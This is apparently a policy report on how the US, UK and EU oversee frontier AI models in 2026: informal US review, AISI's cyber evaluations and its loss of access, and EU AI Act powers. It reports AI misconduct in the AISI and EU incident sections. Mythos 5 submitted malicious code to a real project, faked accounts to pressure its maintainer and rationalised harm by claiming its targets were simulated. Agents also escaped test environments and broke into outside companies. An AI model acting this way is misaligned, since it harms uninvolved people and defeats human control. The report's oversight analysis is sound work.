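The government publishes no list of the models it has reviewed, so the best evidence on whether it reviewed Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is what the companies agreed to. Google reportedly attended the August meeting at which companies accepted the framework. Anthropic promised in June to give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, though an update to Fable 5 might not count as one. These commitments give reason to expect reviews, but they do not establish that any took place or how long they lasted.

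### Whether this amounts to licensing

Think tanks from different parts of the political spectrum have argued that the US now has a licensing system in all but name.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps amount to one because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It considers OpenAI's agreement two weeks later voluntary in name only, and calls it "certain" that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. This inference about OpenAI's motive is reasonable, since it fits both OpenAI's explanation for the preview and Under Secretary Kessler's July remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal".

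The libertarian Cato Institute calls the process a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes a formal approval agency for AI but thinks the current arrangement may be worse, because an agency set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. The handling of GPT-5.6 supports much of this complaint, since the government gave no detailed public reasons for limiting the model and has not said what persuaded it to support a wider launch.

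The case offers less support for Londoño's claim that companies will probably face retaliation if they do not submit to testing. OpenAI did submit, and Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so neither case shows what happens to a company that refuses testing. The administration says that Anthropic later refused to fix or withdraw the model, which is different from refusing testing. Anthropic's case suggests that taking part in testing does not protect a developer from export controls.

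Ball made a similar case on the day of the preview, in a post that also appeared as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The foundation is a technology policy group on the right, and Ball disclosed an upcoming job at OpenAI. Ball argued that the executive order had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials running it. Until those officials had a safety standard, Ball argued, they would answer "no" whenever a company asked to release a model to the public.

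That prediction proved wrong within two weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, while the framework was still unfinished. Officials were more willing to allow releases than Ball expected, even without the standard Ball thought they would need. But the lack of a standard also supports Ball's complaint that companies could not know the requirements in advance.

A delay can cost a developer money even if the government eventually approves the release. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, a 13-day delay uses up about a seventh of it, although OpenAI could still sell to its preview customers during the delay.

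All three critics want Congress to act. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Londoño wants a law that limits oversight to significant risks and sets out what officials may do. Ball would have private auditors, possibly certified by the government, examine the companies instead of approving each model.

The White House responds that the executive order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement and that companies decide for themselves. No statute penalises a developer for declining the government's invitation, so OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that Anthropic, too, could in theory have ignored an earlier White House request. The government's leverage then was the threat of a worse relationship. By late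 June the government had also shown that it could take a model off the market in an evening, using a power that the order's disclaimer does not limit.

If the reports are right that officials had to approve each customer before it could use GPT-5.6, "licensing" is a fair description of the 13-day preview. It is less clear whether the term fits the public launch, because OpenAI never tested whether it could go ahead without the government's agreement.

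Informal review still has a practical advantage, because testers and engineers who talk directly can adapt faster than legislation. In June, models with serious hacking abilities were arriving within weeks of each other, and Congress had passed no law to deal with them. Ball agreed with the administration that something had to be done, but warned that a safety standard written that day might be irrelevant by September. Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

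By those criteria, the GPT-5.6 review did reasonably well on speed. Outsiders could not understand the process, and they cannot judge its fairness because the government has refused to name the partners it cleared. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Nothing suggests that officials showed such favouritism with GPT-5.6, but outsiders could not have detected it.

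The administration also has a legal reason to insist that it approved nothing. Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme would be lawful only if it relied on an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. The executive order does neither, and courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had no plausible basis in law. The Commerce Department did cite a statute when it acted against Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request, so the company and its waiting customers had no formal order to challenge in court.

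## The UK AI Security Institute: testing that depends on company consent

The British government relies on AISI's tests of models that developers agree to share, and has not tried to approve or delay the release of any frontier model. In April 2026 AISI's tests provided some of the best outside evidence of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. In September Anthropic launched a later model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first, and British ministers had no legal power to require a test.

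### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It scored a few points lower in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, so a small gap between two models probably means little.

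Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

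AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might have got further. At the prices Anthropic set for Project Glasswing, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount, depending on how much of the text was read by the model rather than written by it.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

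The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed that simulation. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in AISI's first report on it. The results for Mythos Preview changed considerably without a new model launch, which gives testers a reason to want continuing access to a model as well as access before release.

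The May results also estimate how fast models' hacking ability is growing. AISI measures the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of both trends.

AISI could not be sure how far ahead the two models were, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It did not know whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. It began work on harder simulations with active defences.

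### The July incident

The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during AISI's own testing in July, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A person rejected the code, so the project came to no harm.

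AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the setup did not resemble ordinary commercial use. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions taken by Mythos 5.

AISI's researchers then recreated the episode in simulation to find out why it had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less prominently.

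The incident embarrassed AISI, which has since tightened its test environment and monitoring. It also led to a finding that ordinary customers could hardly have made, because they do not get the model with its safeguards off.

### Advice to businesses and banks

The British government used AISI's April results mainly to warn people. AISI told organisations to take basic precautions, such as installing security updates promptly, controlling who can access what, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs. It pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI's advice was sensible because the simulated networks in its tests were weak in the areas it covered.

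On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement to banks and other regulated financial firms. They said current frontier models can already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. AISI had been more cautious because it had not yet tested the models against a defended network.

According to the statement, boards should understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and should fund the replacement or protection of systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to sort and fix large numbers of flaws quickly, including those in open-source code and outside suppliers' products, using automation where appropriate. They should consider automated defences that can keep pace with automated attacks, and should be able to recover quickly from successful attacks.

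A note at the end explains that the statement introduces no new expectations. The firms were already subject to rules on operational resilience, meaning their ability to keep services running through disruption, and the statement reminds them what those rules require when attackers have better tools. That gives it some weight with banks, although it does nothing to get them the tools. (The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, took up the risk internationally through the Financial Stability Board.)

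The government also held talks on access to Mythos Preview for British firms. Neither it nor Anthropic appears to have announced an agreement guaranteeing such access, and later events suggest there was none. British firms' access has depended on what Anthropic offered and the US government allowed. The Financial Times' partial list of countries in Project Glasswing's June expansion does not include Britain. After the export controls, Mythos 5 returned first to US institutions, and in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. Some British firms may have used Anthropic's code-scanning product since August, but it gives them no direct access to the model.

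### The launch of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable US organisations had. The FT called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before release. British officials told the FT they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

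The government avoided criticising Anthropic. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson says that AISI still works closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". The spokesperson adds that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions and has not publicly explained the decision.

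The exclusion meant that any findings from AISI would come too late to inform the safeguards at launch. As Ticong points out, a developer can still change its safeguards before launch in response to what testers find. The public also had only Anthropic's word on whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. After the July incident, Anthropic ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI was the obvious body to check whether the new model was better, since its staff had discovered the problem.

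AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 as any customer can, but a test of that version would mostly be a test of its filters.

### How far US policy was responsible

At first, the US government's role was only suspected. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

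The request is therefore well confirmed, but its connection with Mythos 5.1 is less certain, because the report came more than three weeks after that launch and Anthropic declined to comment. Still, Anthropic's launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access, including abroad. Politico concluded that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Compliance is the most likely explanation for the limited release, although no company or government has confirmed it for this model.

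It does not explain why AISI could test Mythos 5 in July, when that model too was available only to selected US organisations, or GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks that it did not have Mythos 5.1. A rule that the US goes first could produce all three results if American officials sometimes finish early enough to leave AISI time to test before the launch. The July incident may also have mattered, since Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after it, but nobody has produced evidence that this was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

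The request also covered models unrelated to Project Glasswing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so even a short wait would have used up the time before their release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

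No published US rule forbade the companies to share a model with AISI, so Politico's word for the original request, "asked", is legally more accurate than Butcher's description of it as an order. But after the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason not to refuse. The reversal was just as informal. The White House has not published it and could change its position again at short notice.

AISI has tested at least some later models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports AISI's finding that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. There is no public sign that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or has tested a newer Anthropic model, though it may have done so privately, since it doesn't have to publish every test. The October reversal removed Washington's objection, but it is unclear whether AISI regained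 the access to Anthropic's models that it had before September.

### What AISI can demand

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no legal power to require anything from a developer. It cannot choose which version of a model it gets or when, and developers do not have to tell it about incidents or fix the problems it finds. It can advise ministers, publish results and talk to a developer's engineers for as long as they are willing.

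An earlier government bill would have changed this reliance on company consent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while the bill was being drafted, describes how it would reportedly make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The bill has not become law.

Ministers later argued that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Feryal Clark gave that answer in July 2025 when asked about statutory powers for AISI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in the House of Lords that October. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Narayan repeated the argument on 28 April 2026, three weeks after the Mythos announcement, when asked about independent safety assessments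 for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities.

Regulating how AI is used suits a bank that assesses loans with it, because the bank already has a regulator. The approach is unsuited to a model that can break into computer networks, because the user may be a criminal whom no regulator supervises, and because it gives nobody the right to examine the model beforehand.

Pressure for a law grew over the year. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law. These include access to models, the power to stop a release, mandatory incident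 reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and controls on how developers use models internally before release.

In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government has struggled to agree on how far rules should go. A few days later, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that no country could deal with the problem alone.

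The nearest thing to a new power came that month in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services. Butcher relayed a report that ministers would amend the bill to tighten infrastructure operators' duty to report security breaches involving AI. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a much broader government amendment. By Smith's account, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

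The bill's powers could apply to a model's developer indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or a data centre relied on the model. They would presumably not apply if no essential service in Britain used the model, which could easily be the case in its first weeks with a few American partners. Smith complains that Parliament would get almost no time to examine such wide discretion, and even someone who wants the powers could fairly object to that.

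Ministers have ruled out a general duty to submit models for testing, whatever happens to that amendment. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international safeguards before any dedicated British law, and hopes to secure them through its G20 presidency in 2027. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that legislating might have meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Reynolds objected only to making it compulsory.

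### Deeper access or more dependence

Reynolds's argument is partly about AISI itself. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator. Such access is valuable. Ticong recalls that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in configurations it did not offer the public, along with internal security information. The researchers worked with early safeguards and classifier data, and Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found.

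A law could require a company to hand over a finished model, but it would be harder to write one that makes engineers explain which part of a filter worries them or share an unfinished safeguard in time for someone to break it. Companies are usually more guarded with an inspector who can fine them than with a research partner. AISI's repeated discovery of jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's work on fixing them, depended on a research partnership.

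A developer that wants help with its safeguards would still want that help if the law also set a minimum, such as a right to examine each major model before its release. Opponents of that minimum have to argue that developers, or the US government, would retaliate by withholding models from Britain altogether.

The events of September count against relying on goodwill to protect testers' access. Britain had passed no AI law, and its testers lost access anyway because of a decision in Washington. But quiet lobbying apparently got the decision reversed within about two and a half weeks of its becoming public, and that might have been harder if ministers had also been threatening American companies with sanctions.

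Smith cites research on how often developers delay or withhold models in particular markets. Compared with the US, this happened to 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has much stricter AI rules. Smith takes the figures as a warning about regulation, though Britain has had delays even without an AI law. The figures concern the sale of models, so they provide little evidence about whether AISI would keep its privileged access.

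Critics drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 episode. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the more fundamental problem was that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

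If McBride is right, a British law would help less than Newton-Rex hopes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that listed the ten gaps, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. A law setting conditions for sale in Britain could have covered Fable 5.1. A well-drafted one could have required Anthropic to give AISI that model with its safeguards off, which would have provided much of what AISI was missing. Anthropic could then have complied or kept Fable 5.1 out of Britain too, depending on how much the British market was worth to it and what the White House thought.

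Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI has also published more than CAISI about these models, as it did with GPT-5.6, so when a developer excludes AISI, Americans lose a source of information about their own companies' models.

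## The European Union: asking for access, then gaining legal powers

The European Union began asking for access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a successor by September. On 2 August the European Commission gained legal powers that Britain does not have. It can demand access to AI models on the EU market, test them, restrict their availability and fine their developers. So far it is known to have used these powers only to ask questions. Its first formal investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, may open in December 2026 or January 2027.

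### ENISA's wait for a Mythos model

All eleven outside organisations that Anthropic named at the launch of Project Glasswing were American, and the EU's institutions got no access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that the institutions still had no access despite talks with Anthropic. Around the same time Anthropic declined to discuss the model with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

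Some speakers at the hearing thought Brussels was paying too much attention to one model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated AI. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to get the basics right. Six of the 27 member states had not yet put NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law.

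OpenAI was quicker to offer access. In May George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission offering a new model that could find software flaws. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting national governments. LaCasse describes OpenAI as presenting itself as an alternative to Anthropic, and the company surely saw the commercial opening. By 10 September ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun releasing a week earlier.

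The Commission sent officials to San Francisco at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) says they planned to ask for EU access to Mythos. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make the agency the first EU body with the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

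The Financial Times reported prematurely that ENISA had received access. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, and the EU first had to set up secure access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was now to agree on the terms of that access. The caution made sense because Glasswing's members had the model without blocking filters.

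The two sides were still working on this when the US export controls of 12 June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. ENISA was due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* says they had arranged the meeting before the order. But Anthropic now needed a US licence to give a European agency those models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported on 25 June that the Commission had taken the matter to the White House.

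ENISA still waited ten weeks after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the parties spent months negotiating how far the agency could use Mythos 5. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had received it three months earlier.

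So ENISA has used a Mythos model, but there is no public sign that it ever used Mythos Preview, the one the EU had asked for. It also did not get the newest model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days before the announcement, for US organisations only.

It is hard to tell whether the EU's new powers helped. Regnier had said in May that once they took effect, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed", and ENISA got its model less than six weeks after they took effect. But the law gives those powers to the Commission, not to ENISA, and there is no sign that the Commission used them to get the model. The end of the American controls had also removed the biggest obstacle.

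### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. These models are the most capable ones, and their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others.

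These developers must test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the machines that run it from theft. The risks include help with cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

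Developers can release a model without anyone's permission, so these rules are not a licensing system. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which is the closest the rules come to requiring advance warning. Developers plan training runs of this size long in advance, so the notice should often arrive before the model is finished.

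In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the details. For example, a developer should submit a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

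For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model and ask for changes. But the Commission said at the start of August 2026 that the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting, so the panel was apparently not yet working when Mythos Preview appeared in April.

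### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission can now require a developer to hand over information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving false information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

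The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission may use these powers. Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The UK's AISI can get such access only by asking developers for it. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the Commission's evaluation, so the Commission can presumably insist on a version without safeguards. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would stop the company from watching the tests and learning what the testers look for.

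In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's June letter did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the documents behind those findings, with business secrets removed.

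### Models that Europeans cannot buy

The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only for models they supply in the EU. Officials spoke in the spring as if August would settle the question of access to Mythos, but that depends on whether the model is on the EU market.

The Act covers the first supply of a model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free or not on public sale. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in at least seven EU countries, according to a partial list in the Financial Times. Giving those organisations Mythos Preview would very probably count as supply under the Act. The EU's case would have been much weaker in April, when all the named partners were American.

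Mythos 5.1 was again available only to US organisations, so on its own it would seem to be outside the Act. However, the Commission could demand access to its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, with the filters off, and so test more or less the model that ENISA did not get. The Commission could not do this for a restricted model with no public counterpart, such as Mythos Preview in April.

The Act has the least power over models that developers keep in-house. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights.

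That exception may be narrower than it looks, because a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products could have trouble arguing that the model is inessential to them. A preamble guides courts but does not bind them, and no court has ruled on this question. The Commission would also have to find out about the model. The AI Office now has a secure reporting channel for people who work with developers, which could help with this more than any formal power.

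The Act's duties also apply to the most capable open-weight models, but access to these is harder to restrict. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that when Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch, anyone could still download the weights. CEPS proposes obligations for the platforms that host such files, but its own account of copies spreading through mirror sites and torrents suggests that this would at best slow their spread.

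### The incidents and the Commission's questions

The powers were first tested by incidents they had not been designed for. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said some of its models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta also reported an incident.

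OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission before they told the public. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July that the companies would report more and that the Commission would see whether to "follow up more formally". The Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August.

In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The safety inquiry probably reached fewer companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), summarising a Euractiv report, says that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, while a separate set about security went only to selected developers of the most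 advanced models.

The security requests covered how developers keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The requests also covered what access developers give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations is a good one, given FAR.AI's complaint about how developers treat its findings.

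Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, says the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Unlike a body that relies on voluntary cooperation, the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect answers.

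On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the latest account, reported that the proceedings could open in December but that the decision could slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

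If the Commission opens proceedings, it will do so more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. It had no enforcement powers for the first few days of that period, but its response would still be slow for an industry in which OpenAI has released two generations of models since June.

### Whether the research exemption covers the break-ins

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer places it on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc.

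Much depends on which models were involved. OpenAI said they included an unreleased one, which implies that at least one was already on the market. Once a model is on the market, its developer has to assess and reduce the risks from its development and use, and the exemption for pre-market testing no longer clearly applies. The unreleased model is a harder case for the Commission, at least until OpenAI releases it.

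The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act describes such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suggests that the developer planned it. This exception therefore probably does not apply to a model that accidentally got into another company's servers.

There are also policy arguments for and against applying the exemption. It lets companies look for dangerous abilities before anyone can buy the model, and a developer that faces a fine whenever a test goes wrong may test or report less. AISI's own tests went wrong in a similar way in July. The argument against applying it is that the exemption is justified by the fact that laboratory work normally harms nobody outside the laboratory, and Hugging Face was outside.

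The Commission has asked whether the break-ins hit any organisation based in the EU, since the Act is concerned with risks to the EU. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish them for the incidents they disclosed in July, because those happened before its power to fine began on 2 August. The duties themselves already applied when the incidents happened.

The Commission might find a narrower case about models already on sale easier to win. It could ask whether the companies' risk assessments for those models had considered that an agent might escape, and whether the companies changed anything after one did. Leaving out the tests would avoid most of the dispute over research, but it would also leave unreleased models largely unsupervised.

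### A safety unit of about 40 people

In April, Politico reported that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to respond to a major crisis. In a parliamentary answer cited by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

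Forty specialists can write good questions and read the answers, but testing models is harder. Several developers now release new frontier models every few months, and a serious evaluation of hacking ability needs simulated networks that take a long time to build. CEPS argued in June that the office must be able to test these abilities itself instead of relying on what developers say about their own models. There is no public sign that the office has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

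Its lead scientific adviser is now Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to run evaluations, including directly from the 60-member scientific panel. The Commission lists Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, among the panel's members.

The rules on independence require the Commission, before it appoints an expert, to consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, including developers other than the one under evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, but it will make some of these appointments awkward because the people with the most practice in testing frontier models often got it by working for the companies that make them.

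### Whether Europe still has to queue

CEPS complained in June that if the EU had to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, it was "queuing". It added that the US could close even the queue overnight, as the Fable 5 shutdown had shown. (CEPS was wrong to imply that ENISA already had the model, which if anything strengthens the complaint.)

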